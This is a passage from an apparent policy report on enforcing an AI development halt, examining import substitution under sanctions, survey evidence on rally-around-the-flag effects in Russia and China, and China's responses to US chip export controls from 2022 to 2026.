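South Africa still depended on other countries for its expensive weapons. In a separate assessment, the CIA noted that virtually all the combat aircraft, helicopters, missiles, tanks and submarines in service were foreign. South Africa had bought or assembled them before 1977, or had since upgraded them with foreign help. Armscor obtained parts and expertise through front companies and false end-user certificates, which misstate who will receive a weapon. Its G5 howitzer was based on the work of Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, and its Cheetah fighter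 was a French Mirage rebuilt with Israeli help. In 1991 the government cancelled the Carver, a fighter of its own design.

South Africa's "near self-sufficiency" therefore partly reflected its limited needs. For most of this period its army was fighting guerrillas, for which ammunition, rifles and armoured cars were largely sufficient. It struggled more once Angola had modern Soviet fighters. The government pursued self-sufficiency with little regard to cost and paid for much of it through a secret defence account, so the full cost is hard to establish.

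### Russia's food and chips

Western governments sanctioned Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, and much more heavily after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Import substitution worked best in food, where Russia created the shortage itself by banning many Western products in 2014. *Russian Agricultural Industry under Sanction Wars* (2022) finds that the affected imports almost halved within two years. Russia had the land and the farmers, and it had been limiting meat imports since 2003, so the ban hastened a policy already under way.

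Technology was much harder to replace. The Bank of Finland Bulletin describes the import-substitution drive after 2014 as modest in most sectors, and reports that Russian policymakers have since decided that replacing all imports is irrational and impossible. *Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* (Simola, 2024) compared production and import volumes for 22 technology products. According to bne IntelliNews, Russian firms had replaced Western goods in about a quarter of the categories, with no clear link to product complexity. Because the sample included only technology products, it provides little evidence about how much harder it is to replace processors than goods such as cheese.

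Russia has spent more than a decade trying to develop chipmaking technology that it had expected to buy. In 2011 Mikron, a chipmaker near Moscow, agreed with the French-Italian firm STMicroelectronics to start making 65-nanometre chips, an industry standard of the mid-2000s. The partnership stopped after the sanctions of 2014. Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reports that the government then set Mikron a 2028 deadline for mass-producing 65-nanometre chips. Russia's first lithography machine works at 350 nanometres, which heise online's *Chip production* equates with 1990s technology. Its manufacturer began selling it in 2026 and plans a 130-nanometre model from 2027, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). The leading AI chips are made with five-nanometre processes.

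Russian officials now acknowledge the gap in domestic chipmaking. CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, reported that the government plans to make military chips entirely at home by 2036, from design software to materials. For central processors, graphics processors and memory, it plans only to do the design and packaging in Russia and have foreign factories make the chips. Vasily Shpak, the deputy industry minister, said Russia does not invest enough to compete across the whole of electronics. In July 2026 the government also lowered its 2030 target for home-made electronics in the state sector from 80% to 58.7%, according to CNews.

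CNews expects Russian firms' revenue from domestically made chip materials to rise from about 100 million roubles in 2024 to 1.7 billion roubles (about $23 million) in 2026. Because the 2024 base was so small, this 17-fold growth matters only if it lasts.

Russia's import substitution in chips may not last, because its chipmakers are short of customers. Imports still make up more than 70% of the chips supplied to the Russian market, and over 80% of firms in the industry name weak and unpredictable demand at home as their main problem, according to a consultancy's study reported by the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). More than half the firms saw demand fall in 2025. *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that profit from sales at Angstrem, a defence supplier, fell by 98% that year. A planned factory for analogue chips was meant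 to open by the end of 2026 and meet all of Russia's demand for them, but The Moscow Times (2026) reported in January 2026 that construction had not started.

### Rerouted and relabelled goods

A sanctioned country can keep its shops stocked and its factories running by buying the same foreign goods through third countries, without necessarily replacing them with its own. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) separates rerouting from replacement for Russia after February 2022. Western bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. The study compares sanctioned with unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion, so that shocks common to both cancel out. Direct imports of sanctioned goods fell by 55% on average relative to unsanctioned goods, while imports of sanctioned goods from countries friendly to Russia, such as China and Turkey, more than doubled.

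Russian customs records list both the country that shipped each item and the country that made it, so Egorov and colleagues could check where the goods sold by friendly countries were made. Nearly all the increase in imports from those countries was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it consisted of goods made in the sanctioning countries. Rerouting made up for about half the loss, leaving total imports of sanctioned products 27% lower through 2023.

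Russian suppliers do not appear to have filled the remaining gap. Revenue at the firms that used to import these goods fell by about 14%, and by nearly 18% in science and technology, and competitors did not make up the difference. The affected firms also received 16% less freight by rail from within Russia, which suggests that they shrank rather than switching to Russian inputs. Rail mostly carries bulky goods, however, so these shipments would not show a switch to Russian electronics. The data also end in 2023, before new factories would have had much time to open.

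Imports of a short list of components that Ukrainian intelligence considers critical for Russian weapons, however, did not fall significantly. A state can apparently keep getting a few items it prioritises, even while the rest of its industry suffers.

Researchers disagree about how much more Russia pays for sanctioned goods. *From sanctions to price surges*, a Bank of Finland study based on other countries' export records, finds that their prices rose, often drastically, even when the seller's government had imposed no sanctions. Egorov and colleagues found no extra rise in value per kilogram across sanctioned products. They suggest buyers may have switched to cheaper or poorer versions, which would hide a price rise in their data.

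Official figures for domestic production have a similar weakness. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Industry Imitates Import Substitution, Degrading Technologically* (2026) describes "formal import substitution", in which a product counts as Russian although its essential parts are foreign. According to the agency's figures for machine tools, reported by 112.ua, the domestic share of the finished product has reached 70%, but Russia still imports 80–95% of the electronic controls and sensors. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to belittle its industry, but Russian suppliers describe a milder version of the same pattern in www1.ru's *Russian gadgets are changing before our eyes* (2026). They say that resistors and diodes are largely available domestically but complex chips are still difficult. A 70% domestic share gives little protection against sanctions if the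 remaining 30% includes parts that Russia cannot make.

Outsiders will find newer claims harder to check. The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 omit shipments in 180 categories of high-tech goods that earlier data had included.

### Estimates across many countries

Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier compared 160 countries between 1976 and 2012 in *The impact of UN and US economic sanctions on GDP growth* (2015). UN sanctions reduced the target's annual growth in income per head by more than two percentage points on average, and the effect lasted ten years. US sanctions reduced it by 0.75 to one point for seven years. Governments often impose sanctions on countries already in crisis or at war, so some of this loss would probably have happened anyway, though Neuenkirch and Neumeier tried to allow for that.

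If import substitution usually made up for sanctions, these averages would be close to zero. But they cover whole economies, and a government can protect one favoured industry while everyone else becomes poorer, as South Africa did with arms. The estimates are therefore better evidence about how much a crash programme would hurt a holdout's economy than about whether the programme would work.

### What makes substitution possible

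Four conditions explain most of the difference between the successes and the failures, but three countries are too few to test them properly, and the conditions tend to occur together. The table shows how they apply to advanced AI chips.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple product | Rhodesian household goods, Russian food, South African ammunition | South African fighters, Russian processors | Among the hardest goods in the world to make |
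| Large home market | Russian food | Russian chips | Large in China; small in most other likely holdouts |
| Prior industrial skill | Rhodesian factories, South African vehicle and electronics firms | Russian microelectronics, which collapsed in the early 1990s | Substantial in China; little or none in most others |
| Alternative supplier | Rhodesia's neighbours; Turkey and China for Russia | South African aircraft, once open purchases stopped | Smugglers and older chips; no second maker of the most advanced lithography machines |

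The home market matters more for chips than for most goods because a chip factory costs a great deal to build and comparatively little to run. A producer with few customers has to spread the building cost over few chips, which makes them expensive, and customers then prefer smuggled ones. A small holdout that subsidised its own chip industry would probably end up in Russia's position. China has the customers and many of the engineers, so its response to chip controls is a much harder test.

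An alternative supplier helps a sanctioned state get what it needs but can hold back the domestic industry that is supposed to replace imports. In 2026 the analysis site Re: Russia described "reverse import substitution" in Russia, where imports, above all vehicles and machinery from China, met demand as it recovered. A leaky blockade might therefore slow a holdout's own chip production, while a tight one would give local chipmakers a captive market.

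The case for tolerating some chip smuggling holds only if the smuggled chips are harmless, and under a low computing limit they would not be. A thousand H100s, if they worked together as efficiently as sixteen, would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about twelve days, and would have cost around $31 million in 2025. Russia's weapons makers kept getting far more than a thousand foreign chips. A holdout could break the limit with smuggled hardware long before it had its own chip industry, though a thousand H100s would still be far too few to match the largest programmes of 2025.

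## Survey evidence on whether foreign pressure rallies a population

The rally effect is a rise in public or elite support for a government under foreign pressure. Galtung expected one in Rhodesia, and some opponents of coercive enforcement expect one in any state that stays outside an AI halt. Replacing foreign chips is expensive, and a government can ask its people to bear more of the cost if they blame a foreign enemy for it.

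For a rally to speed up a national AI programme, people would have to hear about the pressure, see it as an attack on their country, and support the government more, or at least its technology goals. The government would then have to respond with money, engineers or political priority that it would not otherwise have committed. Surveys can measure how people see the pressure and whether their support rises, but not what happens to budgets.

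*Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021), a Yale dissertation on Chinese public opinion, gives two reasons why support for a government might rise under foreign pressure. People may feel closer to their own group and avoid criticising the government for fear of looking unpatriotic. Or they may reassess their leaders based on how well they handle the conflict, in which case support can fall again if the pressure starts to hurt.

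### Frye's experiments in Russia

Comparing a government's approval before and after sanctions can mislead, because the conduct that brought the sanctions may itself be popular. Timothy Frye, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the conduct by reminding randomly chosen respondents of the sanctions and comparing their answers with those of the other respondents. *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017) describes two nationally representative surveys that asked people how far they supported the Russian leadership, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The table shows the average answers.

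| What people heard before the question | November 2016 (2,000 people) | January 2017 (1,600 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The United States has levied sanctions on Russia | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The European Union has levied sanctions on Russia | 3.46 | – |
| The United States levied sanctions over the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

Reminding respondents of American sanctions lowered support by 0.12 points in the first survey and raised it by 0.12 in the second, and neither change was statistically significant. Mentioning Crimea raised support by 0.36 points, which Frye calls 36 percentage points but is 9% of the scale's range. Frye concludes that Russians had rallied around the annexation, not the sanctions. The journal version, *Economic sanctions and public opinion*, adds that information about sanctions led some groups to withdraw support from the government.

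These results are stronger evidence against a large rally than against a small one. Frye's January result (p = 0.24) is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.3. Respondents had also lived with the sanctions for more than two years, so reminding them of the sanctions could not show how people reacted when the measures were new. The sanctions mostly hit firms and individuals involved in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and Frye thinks this narrow scope may have made it harder for the Kremlin to use them to mobilise the public.

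In an AI halt, the closest parallel to Crimea would be the targeted country's AI programme. If people are proud of it, hearing that foreigners want to stop it could raise support for the government even if sanctions alone would not.

The sanctions did damage opinion of the United States. Support for it fell from 2.10 to 1.92 among people reminded of the sanctions in November 2016. In January, people who heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions rated the United States 0.31 points higher than those who heard nothing. This is mildly encouraging for conditional pressure, because resentment seems to ease when people expect relief, though some of the improvement may reflect views of Trump himself.

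### Russian approval ratings in 2014 and 2022

Polls taken at the time mostly support Frye's reading of 2014. The Levada Centre, an independent Russian pollster, put President Putin's approval at 65% in January 2014, 80% in March, when Russia annexed Crimea, and 86% in June. By June, Western governments had sanctioned only a limited list of people and firms. Their main restrictions on Russian banks, arms companies and oil technology came at the end of July, after nearly all of the rise. Approval fell back to the mid-60s in 2018, when the government moved to raise the pension age, although the sanctions were still in force. Frye also noted in The Moscow Times in 2019 that support had dropped since the years after Crimea.

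The polls of 2022 are much less informative about sanctions. Putin's approval rating in Levada's polls rose from 71% in February to 83% in March, but the invasion of Ukraine and the heaviest sanctions came within days of each other, so timing can't separate their effects. In a later poll by Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues, reported in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions*, people who felt an economic pinch were more likely to say Moscow should enter peace negotiations. That looks like the opposite of a rally, although people who already disliked the war may be more likely to notice, or admit, that it has hurt them financially.

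### Chinese opinion during two disputes

Yue looked for a rally in China using a large national survey that was under way in August 2012, when a dispute with Japan over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus, escalated. He compared about 16,000 people interviewed before and after 15 August. The survey had no question about Japan, so he used trust in Americans, Japan's allies, as a measure of hostility to foreigners. That trust fell by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But people did not rate corruption, unemployment, housing or other domestic problems as less serious, and their trust in local officials did not change.

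To study the trade war with the United States, Yue surveyed many of the same internet users in August 2018, during the first round of tariffs, in January 2019, during a truce, and in August 2019, after the conflict had escalated again. Hostility to the United States was higher in both periods of escalation, by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale, though in 2018 only among people who followed the dispute closely. The part of their loyalty that Yue could measure, how strongly they preferred being a citizen of China to being a citizen of another country, did not change. People with more of this loyalty were more opposed to public criticism of the government, but people who were more anti-American were not. Anger at a foreign power therefore doesn't automatically lead to support for one's own government.

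Sha finds a stronger reaction in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*. The trade war raised both anti-Americanism and nationalism more in Chinese regions that had traded more with the United States. The two results may be compatible, because a rise concentrated in the most exposed regions could be too small to notice in a national average. The internet users in Yue's sample were also richer and more urban than most Chinese people, and may have been better protected from the tariffs.

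Yue also tested whether people want their government to resist. He showed invented endings to the dispute to 2,110 people in August 2018 and to 1,398 in January 2019. In some, China gave way and the United States dropped tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods, while in others China held out and the tariffs stayed. People approved of holding out because it made China look resolute, but approved less if they thought it would hurt the economy. In August, concern about the economy had less than a fifth as much weight as concern about China's reputation. By January it had about half as much, and among people friendlier to the United States the two had almost equal weight. The published version, *External coercion and public support* (Yue 2025), also reports that people became more sensitive to expected losses over time.

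This suggests that support for defying a halt coalition might weaken as costs mount. But tariffs threaten jobs across the economy, while chip denial mainly hurts technology firms, so most people might barely notice it and have little reason to stop supporting defiance.

### Support for technology goals

A government doesn't need higher approval to expand an AI programme if people already want the programme to succeed. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China in which American protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. Some of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States, but some was lower support for trade with any country. Both attitudes would make it easier to win public support for a policy of self-reliance.

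*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports an experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users of American competition in AI and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people, especially men and university graduates, more willing to share personal data with private companies. AI developers can use such data directly. The reminders also made people more likely to think that data is important for Chinese firms' success in AI. According to the plan registered beforehand, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), the experiment was to run in May and June 2021 with 2,400 people, in groups of about 250 to 300.

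Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing for an AI rally, because the reminders changed attitudes to sharing data, which an AI programme needs. But it is much easier to say one would share data than to share it or pay higher taxes. The reminder about competition involved no punishment, so part of the effect probably comes from rivalry itself, and that rivalry would continue whether or not a coalition denied China chips.

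A more recent survey, reported in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026), asked 2,506 Chinese adults how China should respond if the United States kept restricting chip exports. The Carter Center, an American non-profit, and Emory University carried out the survey between October 2025 and January 2026.

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths, metals that foreign manufacturers need | 40% |
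| Invest more in China's own chip industry | 35% |
| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate directly with the United States | 4% |

The most popular answer was to hurt the United States, ahead of building up China. Zeller and colleagues think this may reflect frustration with American policy. It may also reflect recent success, since they note that restricting rare earths had worked for China in 2025. In the same survey, 62% wanted China to retaliate in a new trade war even if that harmed its own economy, but only 35% supported subsidies for industries hurt by American tariffs. Those answers fit a demand for retaliation better than one for a crash programme. However, the poll has no comparison group, and many who chose investment in chips might have wanted it even without export controls.

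Only 4% chose negotiation, which should worry a halt coalition, but this does not show that the Chinese public rejects any deal. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs. People may reject talks held under chip controls and still accept an agreement that treats China as an equal.

### Why some governments gain from sanctions

Russia and China are only two cases. In *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, Grauvogel and von Soest (2015), of the GIGA institute in Hamburg, studied 120 episodes of sanctions against authoritarian regimes between 1990 and 2011. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each case on several conditions to find combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. Their main conclusion was that sanctions strengthen a regime that succeeds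 in using them to justify its rule. They found that this happens most often when the sanctions target the whole population, the regime already has strong claims to legitimacy, and it has few links with the country imposing the sanctions.

China's government has strong claims to legitimacy, based on economic growth and on national revival after foreign humiliation. But chip controls do not target the whole population, and China trades extensively with the United States, so the controls should produce only a weak rally. The full economic isolation at the end of the middle-power plan would fit the pattern for a rally much better, because it would hit everyone and each round would cut links that had given the population something to lose. Frye's suggestion about narrow sanctions on Russia is consistent with this, which gives a coalition some reason to prefer measures aimed at AI firms over a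 general embargo.

The method finds conditions that occur together but can't establish that one causes another. The outcome studied was also whether authoritarian rule survived, and a regime can grow stronger under sanctions without building anything faster. Earlier research found that sanctions often raise support for the regime. Sejersen's *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020) uses a survey experiment in Venezuela to test whether the way the sender presents sanctions can prevent this.

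### What people hide from pollsters

People in authoritarian states may not tell an interviewer what they think. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) reports that Chinese citizens express extremely high support for the regime, but that true support is probably lower. *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* (Gueorguiev) notes that polling restrictions make it hard for outsiders to survey Chinese citizens at all. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* also warns of self-censorship, but says that other organisations' repeated surveys on international issues have found similar patterns.

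An experiment removes some of this problem. If the same share of critics hide their views in both groups, the difference between the groups will still be roughly right. But the difference will overstate the rally if a reminder of foreign hostility makes criticism feel more dangerous. Suppose 70% of people truly support the government and half of the rest pretend to, so that 85% express support. If the reminder leads two-thirds of the critics to pretend, expressed support rises by five points to 90%, even though true support is still 70%.

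Researchers can reduce respondents' fear of answering honestly with a list experiment. One group sees, for example, three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for the leadership. Everyone says only how many they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.6, the difference of 0.7 implies that about 70% agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has revealed their own view of it. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add noise, and even larger ones to detect a small change caused by sanctions.

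Yue found no rally, and that result is less vulnerable to respondents hiding their views than a finding of a rally would be. Fear of looking unpatriotic during a crisis should have pushed expressed support up, but it stayed flat. It had room to rise, since people gave local officials an average trust score of only 4.8 out of 10. However, Yue asked about local officials because questions about the central government are very sensitive, so he could have missed a rally around Beijing alone.

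### Who decides on a strategic programme

Even if foreign pressure does rally the public, spending on strategic programmes may not change, because a few people usually make those decisions. Neither Pakistan's decision to build a bomb nor South Africa's secret arms spending required a rise in public support first. Public support probably matters more when a programme is so expensive that it lowers living standards for years, since the government would then have to worry about discontent.

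Elites may react to pressure differently from the public. Frye (2017), in *Are sanctions pushing Russians to 'rally around the flag'?*, allows that sanctions may have been changing the attitudes of Russian foreign-policy elites even though public support for the leadership had barely moved. Officials know more than the public about which imports a programme depends on, and the heads of technology firms can lose a great deal from a wider conflict. Interviews would be better evidence of their views than national polls, but officials and executives have even more reason than ordinary citizens to guard their answers.

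Leaders' public responses give some indication of how a population reacts to foreign pressure. Yue describes how Xi Jinping responded to the trade war that began in 2018 by repeatedly stressing stable employment, finance, trade and investment, and by trying to restore private entrepreneurs' confidence. Xi seems to have thought that the pressure had made people anxious and in need of reassurance. A leader in that position may still spend more on chips, regardless of public opinion, because he fears dependence on foreign suppliers.

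## How the Chinese state responded to chip controls from 2022 to 2026

China's leaders were worried about depending on foreign chips, and were working to reduce that dependence, long before Washington cut off the best ones.

### Chip policy before October 2022

In 2008 the State Council, China's cabinet, began a national research project on chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines. The Council's June 2014 guidelines called for mass production of 16- and 14-nanometre chips by 2020, and a state investment fund for the industry, usually called the Big Fund, followed that September. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of May 2015, aimed to make 40% of core components and key materials domestically by 2020 and 70% by 2025. When these plans were made, American controls affected few of China's chip purchases.

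The first shock came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. ZTE had to stop most of its operations until the department lifted the ban in July. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, ZTE's much larger rival, on the Entity List, which names organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. A year later it began to cut Huawei off from chips that foreign factories make with American tools.

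Chinese policy became more ambitious in the same years. In July 2019 Shanghai's stock exchange opened the STAR Market, a section for technology firms that also admits unprofitable companies. A second round of the Big Fund followed in October. In December the Financial Times reported that government offices had been ordered to replace foreign computers and software within three years. In August 2020 the State Council exempted factories making chips of 28 nanometres or smaller from corporate income tax for up to ten years.

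FDD is therefore right that China's ambition to become self-sufficient and its first fund predate the controls. But much of what Beijing did between 2019 and 2022 came after Washington had shown, by withholding parts from ZTE and Huawei, that it could cripple a Chinese company. Comparing China before and after October 2022 measures only what the later controls added to the effect of the earlier ones.

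### The three rounds of the Big Fund

| Round | Date | Capital | Increase on the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | – |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | 47% |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | 69% |

The third round came to 344 billion yuan, about 15% more than the roughly 300 billion it would have reached had it grown by the same proportion as the second. Reuters had reported in September 2023 that Beijing was preparing a third round with a target of 300 billion, so the rule Washington issued that October did not prompt the fund, though it may have helped enlarge it.

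Even this modest increase is uncertain. The third round runs for 15 years and the earlier ones for ten, so its capital per year is only about 12% higher than the second's. But China's six largest state banks, which had no stake in the earlier rounds, put in 114 billion yuan, which suggests that chips had become a higher political priority. The fund's capital also excludes local subsidies and tax relief. Two earlier rounds are a weak basis for a trend, especially as the second came after the Huawei listing.

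### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. They withheld from China AI chips above a performance threshold, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also withheld equipment and the help of American engineers from Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, the level the 2014 guidelines had aimed for. BIS later said the aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

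Beijing's first formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In March 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened a security review of the American memory chip maker Micron, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. This did China fairly little harm, because South Korean and Chinese firms could supply similar memory. Beijing did not restrict purchases of Nvidia's chips at the time, which it could not replace.

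The more lasting change was in who ran the programme. In 2023 Xi created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that ranks above the ministries. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that it coordinates the effort to overcome Western technology restrictions under Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the party's top committee. The commission's creation is good evidence that the programme was a political priority, but it publishes neither its budget nor its plans, so outsiders cannot tell how much money came with it.

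Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips more slowly and so stayed under the threshold. On 17 October 2023 BIS changed the threshold to catch them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* reports that the new rules kept the 2022 licensing requirements and closed loopholes in them. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* reports that the rules also covered more countries through which chips might reach China, and that BIS added 13 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

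Three days later Beijing announced that exporters of certain kinds of graphite would need licences. It had imposed the same requirement on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, that summer. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of approved processors for government computers, all from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported the following March that the accompanying purchasing rules would phase out Intel and AMD. The rules mostly continued the replacement order of 2019, although they look like a reaction to the controls.

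### December 2024 and the minerals ban

On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) states that the rules are meant to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons, AI and computing.

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day with Announcement No. 46, which stated that China would in principle no longer permit exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with both civilian and military uses. The announcement also imposed stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites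 American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Within a week, China also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia.

Beijing restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and extended the restrictions in October, during a dispute over tariffs as well as chips. Trump and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, and Beijing suspended the October measures and its ban on mineral exports to the United States for about a year. The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down. Such retaliation makes denying chips to China more damaging for the countries that do it, as Yea's model of export controls predicts. But it does not produce AI chips, so it is weak evidence on whether chip controls sped up China's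 programme.

### The H20: blocked, released, then refused

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the US export rules of October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

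By then Beijing was less willing to let its companies buy Nvidia's chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Beijing effectively halted H20 sales around August, according to a Reuters report relayed by TradingPedia (2026). In September, the Financial Times reported, the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that the government had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

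The security concern may have been sincere, since members of Congress had proposed location tracking for exported AI chips that May. It also benefited Huawei and other Chinese chip designers, which gained customers that Nvidia lost.

### The H200 from January 2026

Washington then offered the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS put this into effect with a rule of 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips up to about the H200's level, BIS would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

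The conditions were strict:

- Sales to China of any chip could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.
- An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The presumption of denial still applied to more powerful chips and to the foreign operations of Chinese companies. A Chinese firm could therefore apply to import H200s into Shanghai, but was unlikely to get a licence for its data centre in Malaysia.

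According to Quartz, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Under the cap, Nvidia could have filled those orders only after shipping four million H200s to American customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* relays reports that Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted about 200,000.

In early January 2026 the Chinese government told technology companies to pause their orders of Nvidia's H200 while it considered a quota that would make buyers also buy Chinese chips, as The Decoder (2026) reports. Within days officials had limited approvals to special cases such as university laboratories. In the week that the American rule took effect, customs officers told agents that the H200 could not enter the country. A person briefed on the order called it "basically a ban for now" in Tech Newsday's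 *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* (2026). At the end of January Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. The policy was therefore closer to rationing than to a permanent ban, with the state deciding who could buy H200s and how many.

The US had expected H200 sales to China to serve its own interests. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a BIS statement that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The reasoning was that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software are slower to adopt Chinese ones. Beijing seems to have refused the chips because it also expected them to slow that adoption. According to a note in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought China was rejecting the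 chip and outfoxing American strategy.

### Rented chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies also rented Nvidia's chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after the controls began. Their data centres sold computing time to Chinese firms. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

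BIS restricted this trade with an interim rule that it filed on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers may divert them to China.

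The American threshold is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or about 750 H100s. That is about 47 times the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. It is meant to hold back large Chinese training runs, and would leave much computing power available that those enforcing a halt would have to find and inspect.

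China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, says that general licensing requirements stay in force and that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce.

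In December 2024 Beijing retaliated within a day. The difference in 2026 is probably due largely to the truce and to Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Her view implies that the controls hurt China, because a government that saw them as a useful spur to its own industry would have less reason to negotiate them away.

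### Lithography, espionage and the stock market

The state also expanded efforts that the fund's accounts do not cover. In September 2024, China's industry ministry published a catalogue listing a domestic lithography machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres or better, far behind ASML's best. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters described the machine as the outcome of a six-year government initiative, which would date its start to about 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back ASML's licence to ship such a machine to China. The denial of lithography machines may well have caused the project, but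 the 2022 rules came too late to have started it.

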